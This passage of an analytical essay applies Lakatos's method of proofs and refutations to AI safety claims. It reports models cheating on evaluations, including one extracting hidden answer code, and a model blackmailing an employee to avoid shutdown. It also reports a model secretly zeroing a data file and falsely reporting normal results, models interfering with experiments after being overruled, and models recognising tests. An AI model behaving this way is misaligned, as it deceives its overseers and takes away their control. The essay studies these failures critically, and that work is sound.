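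Under the old policy, models had to refuse requests for advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer itself would make a harmful act materially easier, which OpenAI calls "meaningful facilitation". A model may now describe in general terms how car thieves work. It must still refuse users who say they want to hurt someone, even if they ask only for general information.

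In training, each response gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed answer to a dangerous question might have h = 1 and s = 0, and earn 0. A curt refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, and earn 0.1, while a refusal that suggests a safe alternative might earn 0.6. But the formula also lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation. An answer with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns 0.7, more than the safe alternative, so which response earns more can depend on how strictly the grader scores borderline answers.

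Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. Those in the second, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. The models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times each, and another model graded the answers against OpenAI's content policy. In the first pair, the new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety otherwise stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on openly malicious requests about illegal acts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on the unclear requests and 10 on the malicious ones.

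These grades can't show that the policy is a good account of harm, since OpenAI wrote the policy and trained the models to follow it. Yuan and colleagues therefore also had people who had not seen the policy compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair, without knowing which model had written which answer.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
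|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe, first pair | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness, first pair | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Share rated safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share won on helpfulness, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The first pair is the better test of the new training, and it shows a small gain in safety and a much larger gain in helpfulness. The human comparisons are better evidence for the gain in helpfulness than the automatic grades. On malicious requests, the automatic helpfulness grade rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. But a plain refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale, so a model that adds some advice to its refusals will score higher almost by definition.

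Yuan and colleagues also report that the remaining failures were milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers in total, so the share did not fall merely because the model added mild failures to the same number of serious ones.

A general answer about car theft counted as a failure under the old policy but doesn't under the new definition. Other answers now count as failures, such as o3's full answer to the innocently worded question about fireworks, which a rule about the request's apparent purpose could excuse. Anyone can test for such failures by asking politely for dangerous details. Yuan and colleagues call the old policy appropriate for early models and present the new one as a change, not as what OpenAI had always meant by safe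 behaviour.

It is less clear whether two outsiders would agree on what counts as meaningful facilitation. The reviewers used their own ideas of harm, so their ratings support the new models but don't test the policy's wording.

A developer who only wants better refusals doesn't need a new definition. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more informative without changing which requests the model refuses. This would improve o3's curt refusal but wouldn't change its full answer to the other question. OpenAI has kept its new definition and applied it more widely. Its September 2026 system card for Astra included separate tests of safe completions for users under 18 and for tasks in which the model acts on its own.

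### Three ways of counting a cheat

Developers sometimes argue that a model is safe because it is not capable enough to do serious damage. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on a counting rule. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

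METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
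| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 3 out of 10 if we count the cheats as failures, 3 out of 5 if we discard them, and 8 out of 10 if we count them as successes. Discarding them throws away half the data, even though it seems neutral. In Sol's case, it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

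METR's standard rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether Sol can do a programmer's job. But it is the least cautious of the three for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because it gives the lowest estimate. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, and getting at hidden code is itself a worrying skill.

METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, and it relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, rather than the 11.3 hours, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. It avoided the problem with the picture frame, where a defender could decide which lines were edges after counting them, because it had a standard rule before it tested Sol and also published what the other rules would give. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post before publication,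 but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported similar misbehaviour, which suggested that it would notice worse tendencies too. The same runs therefore count against the claim that Sol follows the rules and in favour of a claim about OpenAI's monitoring. This reasoning could easily become an excuse for treating every failure as good news. METR partly guards against that by saying it would worry if a future model misbehaved much less often, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. But an honest model would also misbehave less often, so a low count alone couldn't distinguish the two. METR says that doing so would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

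### Checking only the failures

A model may fail a test because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model succeeds only if its repaired code passes tests that it can't see.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models were responsible for the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of them (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the repair. For example, one test looks for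 a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. Another 26 tested for something beyond the described task, and the other 7 had various faults.

If a model had solved 400 of the 500 problems, and none of the 82 flawed ones, removing those 82 would raise its score from 80% to almost 96%. But OpenAI had looked for these flaws only among the problems that o3 often failed. Tests can also be so easy that a wrong repair passes, and we would expect to find such tests among the problems that o3 solved.

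Suppose a model is graded as passing 60 of 100 problems, and one grade in ten is wrong among both the passes and the failures. Six passes should be failures and four failures should be passes, so the correct score is 58. Someone who checks only the failures will correct those four and raise the score to 64, which is further from the truth even though every correction was right. A company that rereads only the conversations its grader marked as harmful has the same problem, because rereading them can only lower its failure rate.

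After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark rather than claiming a higher score, partly because it had found evidence that some scores were too high. It checked all the problems for signs that models had seen them in training, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning referred to a change that the software's developers had made in a later version.

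In February OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It retracted the recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. This time the audit also looked for tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which was the fault human reviewers named most often for 9.4% of the 731 tasks. The reviewers also judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at any model's attempts.

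That order of work helps to show when we may remove a test. Anyone who compares the test for "get_annotation" with the problem description can see that the test rejects correct repairs, regardless of which models failed it. Keeping it would only make the score less accurate. Reviewers who see a model's failure first may look harder for a flaw in the test than they would have after a success.

### Limiting who can use a capability

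On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of hacking ability. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release Astra, but at first only a small group of testers would have access to its most advanced cyber capabilities.

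This resembles strategic withdrawal, as in Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. OpenAI narrowed its claim that Astra was safe to release, so that the claim covered only users and uses for which it expected no severe harm. It did this in advance, rather than waiting for the public to misuse Astra and then excluding each kind of misuse.

OpenAI's condition D is itself a claim that may turn out to be false, because OpenAI has to keep other people away from the restricted capabilities. Beta didn't have this problem, since an L-shaped block doesn't become convex. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Other safeguards, such as programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse, have to stop the remaining 8.5%.

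The restriction also covers harmless work. OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including ones with no direct connection to cybersecurity, and said it would try to reduce these interruptions. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because according to Fortune (2026), the company regards sales of its models for preventing cyberattacks as a critical source of revenue.

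In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and placed both at the critical level. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions, and it admits that both new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cyber work.

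### A release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, the version between these two. It had planned an October release but announced in late September that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

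OpenAI accepted that the tests counted against the model and, like Gamma, gave up the claim, though only for this version. Lakatos calls this response surrender. OpenAI could instead have argued that a persistent assistant is bound to take some initiative, and classed fewer of the model's actions as unauthorised.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models after a pause, with their internet access cut off. The new model did not improve on every safety test. According to Infobae, the GPT-6.2 models more often fail to mention obstacles they met when they report on their work, and OpenAI is investigating why. Astra also shows more signs of recognising when someone is testing it, so its behaviour in tests is a weaker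 guide to its behaviour in use.

Leaving out obstacles sounds close to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public. GPT-6.2 may still be much better in this respect than GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower standard. We can't tell which from Jain's statement, because Jain mentioned a bar without saying where it is. If OpenAI had published the test and the score it required, anyone could have checked whether the next model met the same standard.

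### Anthropic's revised commitment

Companies also make universal claims about their own conduct. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not provide the safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer implies this.

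Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons. The policy required stronger safeguards when a model reached certain capability levels, but it was often unclear whether a model had reached them. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. But these tests did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory study was finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Semafor reports that an executive gave the competitive reason more bluntly, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

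Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined. It says it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Defining them that way would have been close to monster-barring, because the promise would have kept its wording but lost much of its content. Anthropic instead changed the promise openly, and some of the safeguards it had promised are now recommendations for the whole industry.

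Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also changed one of its thresholds. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model could meet the old threshold long before it met the new one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case at either point.

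A footnote in Anthropic's original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This partly supports the defence that the commitment to pause was never absolute. But Williams and Freund note that many people took the commitment to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The footnote is evidence against the charge that Anthropic invented the exception afterwards, but it doesn't help people who relied on the company's description of the policy.

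Williams and Freund at first criticised the change but later saw it more favourably. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a threshold could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to decide that the model had not reached it. The new policy weakens Anthropic's incentive to interpret the definition in its own favour. Williams and Freund also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. But the company can now say in a published report that a risk is unacceptably high and still justify releasing the model.

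By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, with a marked-up copy for each revision. Version 3.0 had introduced a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from Anthropic's models. Outsiders can check whether the reports appear on time. But Anthropic grades its own progress towards the goals and decides what to leave out of the public reports. The policy requires outside experts to review the reports only in certain circumstances.

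## Changing the model after each failure

A carpenter could plug the opening of the picture frame with a block of wood. The plugged frame would have 16 vertices, 28 edges and 14 faces, and 16 − 28 + 14 = 2, so it would satisfy Euler's formula. The original frame would still be a counterexample, because the carpenter would have made a different solid.

AI developers often do something similar. The company whose chatbot gave bomb instructions to a supposed thriller writer can train it to refuse, then keep claiming that it never gives such instructions. Developers call such a change to a model or its safeguards a patch. The patched model is a new system, so the company needs new evidence that the claim is true of it.

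Changing a model to fix one failure can break something that used to work, so the old model's good results do not automatically carry over. By contrast, when Beta excluded the picture frame from his theorem, the cube still satisfied the formula.

To train a model on a failure, developers typically collect prompts that led to it and write the responses they wanted. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make such responses more likely. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the adjustment also affects its responses to other prompts, in ways the developers can't predict.

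The patched chatbot might refuse thriller writers but still help someone who says he is writing a film script. It might refuse whatever story the user tells. Or it might refuse in every conversation but order the ingredients when someone gives it a web browser and a shopping list. If the company only repeats the thriller prompt, it will get a refusal in all three cases. Trying film scripts would show whether the chatbot still helps with those, but the company would have to test it with a browser to find out whether it orders the ingredients.

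### Held-out tests as predictions

Passing a held-out test, one that nobody used in designing the patch, is the closest equivalent to confirming a new prediction. On Worrall's view, Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory because Einstein had no number he could adjust to fit it, whereas Hall chose his exponent to fit the orbit. If developers trained the chatbot on thriller prompts, its refusal of those prompts shows only that the training took effect. If it also refuses film-script prompts that it wasn't trained on, that is evidence of a more general change.

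We can then judge a series of patches roughly as Lakatos judged a series of theories, by asking whether each patch also handles some cases its developers had not seen. If every patch stops one trick and testers soon find another, the developers are in the same position as Beta with his growing list of exceptions.

The comparison is imperfect. Hall's law implied that the Moon's orbit should turn faster, so Brown's calculation counted against it, whereas a patch implies nothing about film scripts. Its designers may hope it will generalise, but if it doesn't, they have no false premise to give up and can simply add film scripts to the training data. They also usually choose the held-out test themselves and may choose an easy one. By Meehl's standard, a pass should impress us only if a model with a narrower patch would probably have failed.

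A held-out test also loses its value if developers keep using it to choose between patches. Suppose a team tries 20 patches that do nothing, and each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The probability that at least one will look like an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Ten failures and what was held out

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest set of held-out results. It covers ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each one, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to correct a small open model through training. Each attempt took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents saw the resulting scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

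They worked on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for each failure. They knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the questions. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a patch achieved:

(new result − original result) / (1 − original result).

If the original model got 0.6 and the patched one 0.8, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using the geometric mean. A patch with scores of 0.9, 0 and 0 on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 0.3 but a combined score of 0, so the agents gained nothing by fixing only one benchmark.

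One more benchmark for each failure was held out. Some of these differed from the others much more than the rest did.

| Failure | What the agents worked on | What was held out |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | Text tasks | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks | HarmBench and JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT, with another family of jailbreaks |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK, a test of honesty | DeceptionBench |
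| Power seeking | A set of text-adventure games and one other benchmark | Other games from the same set |
| Privacy violations | Three benchmarks | Questions from one of the three about European data protection law |

The highest-scoring patch beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the patches had been useless outside the benchmarks the agents worked on, and each equally likely to score better or worse than the original, all ten would have scored better about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a program in which another AI model invents new situations and tries to provoke the failure over several turns. In these tests, the patched models did better than the originals on almost every failure.

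Chen and colleagues compared the leading patches and chose the one with the best held-out result to test with Petri. They acknowledge that the held-out benchmark was no longer independent once they had used it to choose, and they treat Petri as the real test. They chose among only a few patches, rather than the roughly 150 for each failure, so the choice depended less on luck.

The held-out tests were also less demanding because Chen and colleagues required each one to involve the same cause of failure as the benchmarks the agents worked on. Their deception tests, for example, are about models that lie under pressure. They would have excluded a test of models that lie because someone tells them to, since a patch for one problem need not fix the other. This choice is reasonable, but a successful "deception" patch may leave some kinds of deception untouched. A blog post about the study is titled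 *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which matches the evidence better.

The patches generalised much less when the agents worked on only one benchmark, just as defences fitted to known attacks have often failed against new ones. In one such experiment, on hidden instructions, the winning patch achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark. It achieved 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the patched model did worse than the original. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark and made progress on it, but the average change on the benchmarks they hadn't seen was close to zero.

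Some of the jailbreak patches raised their scores by making the model refuse almost everything. Chen and colleagues rejected these patches because the study required the model to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, and with the worst patch it answered only 6%.

They also rejected any patch that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but this check could miss fairly large losses. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten patches they reported, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The test had only 200 prompts, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is harder to explain all ten that way. A patched model might be safer but more often ignore a request to answer in three sentences.

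### Similar examples or reasons

Anthropic has compared different ways of fixing the same failure. In 2025, researchers put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious fix. They generated thousands of scenarios that resembled the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did nothing wrong. The average rate at which it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%.

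Next they kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. When generating the new responses, they told the model to think carefully about ethics and be open about what it was doing, then removed this instruction before training. These responses explained why blackmail or sabotage would be wrong, instead of just ignoring the opportunity.

Finally, they tried training data that looked quite different from the test. In these conversations a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model itself has no opportunity to misbehave. Claude drafted the advice and rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave and why.

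| What the model learned from | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with reasons | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the rewriting | 19% |

Training on the advice gave the same result as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated assessment.

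Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only showing it good behaviour. The 19% in the last row partly supports this, because those answers were about the same dilemmas and still had little effect. But rewriting an answer to fit a long document can change its tone, detail and advice as well as its reasons, and the experiment does not show which of these changes mattered.

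It does show what can go wrong when developers train on something close to the test. The test-like scenarios lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve the results of held-out audits. Anthropic had used such scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Once developers have trained on a test like this, a good result on it is much weaker evidence that the model behaves well, and most of the problem may remain undetected.

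A second study helps explain why the reasons might matter. A set of good examples usually fits more than one rule. For example, someone who knows only that 1, 4 and 9 have an odd number of divisors could exclude all squares, or only 1 and the squares of primes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on different documents. One set of documents explained preferences such as cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

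Li and colleagues then used this method against the kind of misbehaviour seen in the email scenarios. They first trained the models on documents that discussed, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. They then trained them on ordinary conversations without tools or long tasks. In the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, lowered the rates to 48% and 14%.

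But with much more of this conversation data, Qwen3-32B did about equally well with and without the documents, and both versions came close to zero. So the documents may only have reduced the number of examples the model needed, although a harder test might show a difference that this one could not.

They also compared a bare list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the rules and one that divided them into many more specific rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour. One fault was reasoning that reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action, much as Delta kept the word "polyhedron" and changed what it covered. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations.

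Anthropic staff or members of its fellowship programme ran both studies, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on details of how Anthropic trains models. Li and colleagues used open models and published their code, so their experiment is easier to repeat.

### Refusing in words and acting with tools

Kutasov and colleagues also looked into why Claude 4 had blackmailed people. They concluded that its safety training had left a gap, because nearly all of it consisted of chats in which the model could only talk. This had worked well enough while people mostly used Claude to chat, but it did not prepare the model to act by itself with access to an email account.

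To test this, they added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to the chat exercises. The model never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant.

Other companies' models have a similar gap. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and asked them to do things they should not do. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had already requested the forbidden patient data and a report for export. All six models contradicted themselves in this way, and Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such contradictions even when the instructions told the models to check that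 an action was authorised before using a tool.

They graded only the model's final message for refusal, so in some of these cases the model may have fetched the data but withheld it. That is better than handing it over, but a test based only on the message would have counted it as a success even though the model had accessed records without permission.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' responses to the same prompts with and without tools. Models that always refused in text-only conversations broke the rules substantially more often when they had tools. Neither study included retraining, so neither shows how much of the gap it would close.

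A model changed to fix failures on one kind of task can also still fail on another. After Anthropic reported progress on the blackmail test, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues looked for other failures in new fictional scenarios (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). In one, an AI agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment because it would make a model unable to withdraw its consent. The project leader has overruled the agent and scheduled the experiment. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models.

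Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment would do nothing, and reported that everything had gone normally. Claude Opus 4.5 had never misbehaved in Anthropic's own versions of the earlier tests, but here it interfered without permission in 8 of the 20 runs, though it always told the team.

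This result shows that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the blackmail tests did not mean it would leave decisions to the people in charge. It does not show that the patch for blackmail failed, because openly stopping an experiment is much less serious than blackmail, and some people might even approve of it. Lynch and colleagues also warn against ranking the models by these numbers, because they developed the scenario by trying versions of it mainly on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developing it on another model might have made that model look worse.

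### Permitting the misbehaviour during training

Training sometimes teaches a model to misbehave. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a test, it may learn to write code that passes the test without solving the problem, which is an example of reward hacking. The developers could write better tests, but that is expensive, and the model may find a way around those too.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changed the training instructions instead, adding sentences such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case." A model that cheats in response is doing what the user asked, so training is less likely to teach it to cheat when nobody asks. The researchers remove the added sentence after training.

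In one experiment they trained a small model on programming problems where every example solution was a cheat. They then gave it new problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. A solution that passed only the visible test counted as a cheat. Models trained with the extra sentence cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without it. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, probably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid code.

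The method resembles monster-barring because it redescribes a cheat as acceptable. But Wichers and colleagues used the new description only in training. When they tested the model, they counted cheats by the ordinary standard, so the new description could improve the results only by changing the model's behaviour.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, the instruction to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked well, but "respond as if" was much less effective. A separate study, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that a single added instruction could reduce unwanted side effects of training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behaviour can still appear in response to unrelated prompts, and that the method can make it harder for the model to learn what the developers do want. Adding a few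 clean examples in varied contexts reduced both problems.

In all of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the model learned by imitating fixed examples. They did not test the method on models that learn from rewards for their own attempts, which is how reward hacking usually arises, and left that to later work.

### When a narrow patch is worth having

A patch can prevent harm even if it doesn't generalise, whereas excluding the picture frame from a theorem changes nothing about the frame. If a jailbreak is circulating online, many people will copy it word for word, and a patch that blocks only that wording will stop them. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. They object to it for blackmail because they regard blackmail as a symptom of something broader.

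Narrow training can also have broader effects than its designers could count on. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), researchers set up defences for AI agents using 55 tasks involving computer files, then tested the agents in eight other settings, including databases and online shops. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 41.0% to 63.4% of cases, depending on the model. A defence called MAGE gave partial protection in these new settings, cutting the success rate to between 15.9% and 33.6%, and the researchers' own method usually did better.

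Fixes can also accumulate. In Anthropic's experiments, documents about the constitution, advice to users and varied training exercises each added to the improvement in Claude's behaviour. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later training in which the model learned from rewards. Much of this work may soon be automated. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe an AI agent that patches sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help.

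A patch for one failure can make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also tried fixing all ten together. They had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and rejected anything that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. With about 2,400 examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. However, Sonnet had been working to improve the model's results on the same Petri audit that produced this score, so this is weaker evidence than the results for the small models, where the agents had not worked on Petri.

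### Models that recognise a test

Mercury moves the same way whether or not astronomers are watching, but a model can often tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A patch might therefore train the model to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. Holding out some of the tests would not reveal this, because the held-out prompts look like tests too.

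*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen. The model may have picked up accidental features of test prompts, such as their style, or it may behave well in order to pass and pursue something else afterwards. The second would be far more dangerous, but the model could behave the same way in the tests in either case.

Even measuring how often models recognise a test is hard. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this recognition in six open models. They compared each model's internal activity when it read sentences such as "You are talking to a real user" with its activity when it read sentences such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The average difference gave them a signal they could measure for any prompt.

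They found at least one layer in every model where this signal distinguished real users' prompts from test prompts. If we pick one prompt of each kind at random, we can use the signal in the best layer to tell which is which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Test prompts also differ from real users' prompts in style and subject, so part of the signal may reflect those differences.

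At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no mention of being in a test, and the prompts that triggered the internal signal were mostly not the ones where the model mentioned a test. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed the signal towards "test", the models mentioned tests more often. A developer who searches a model's responses for remarks like "this looks like a test" could therefore miss many cases where the model recognizes a test.

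A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a safety claim only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites an experiment in which changing a model's internal signal changed how often it complied with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which mentioning a test made little difference to behaviour.

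In Lynch and colleagues' scenario about the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to show a difference, but there is no sign that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better.

Developers can try to make tests more realistic, and for their larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected patches that increased evaluation awareness. But according to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, some awareness may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a model given such work has good reason to suspect a test.

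Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to judge whether one of the most advanced models was misaligned. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had said so often that it was being tested. A patch that stopped the model from saying this would not have made the results more reliable.

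## Correcting the argument for safety

When a model fails in a way its developers had ruled out, their reasoning was wrong somewhere, and patching the model doesn't show them where. They can look for the assumption that failed, as the Teacher did with Cauchy's proof. Software engineers have a fully automated version of this method.

### Checking a counterexample against the program

A program with ten variables, each with ten possible values, can be in ten billion states. To prove that it never goes wrong, engineers often search a simplified model that merges many of the program's states into one. The simplification can cause false alarms. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues showed how a computer can recognise a false alarm and use it to improve the model.

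One of their examples is a traffic light that cycles from red to green to yellow and back to red. We want to prove that it will always turn red again. Suppose the program also counts passing cars from 0 to 999, although the count doesn't affect the colour. The program then has 3,000 states. Our simplified model ignores the count and merges green and yellow into one state, "go", so it has two states.

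The model allows a step from one of its states to another if the program can step from some state that the first stands for to some state that the second stands for. Red can lead to go because red leads to green, and go can lead to red because yellow does. Go can also lead to itself, because green leads to yellow. A computer searching the model therefore finds an apparent counterexample, in which the light leaves red and stays in go forever. The computer then tries to follow this path in the program.

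| Step | Simplified model | Correct program | Faulty program |
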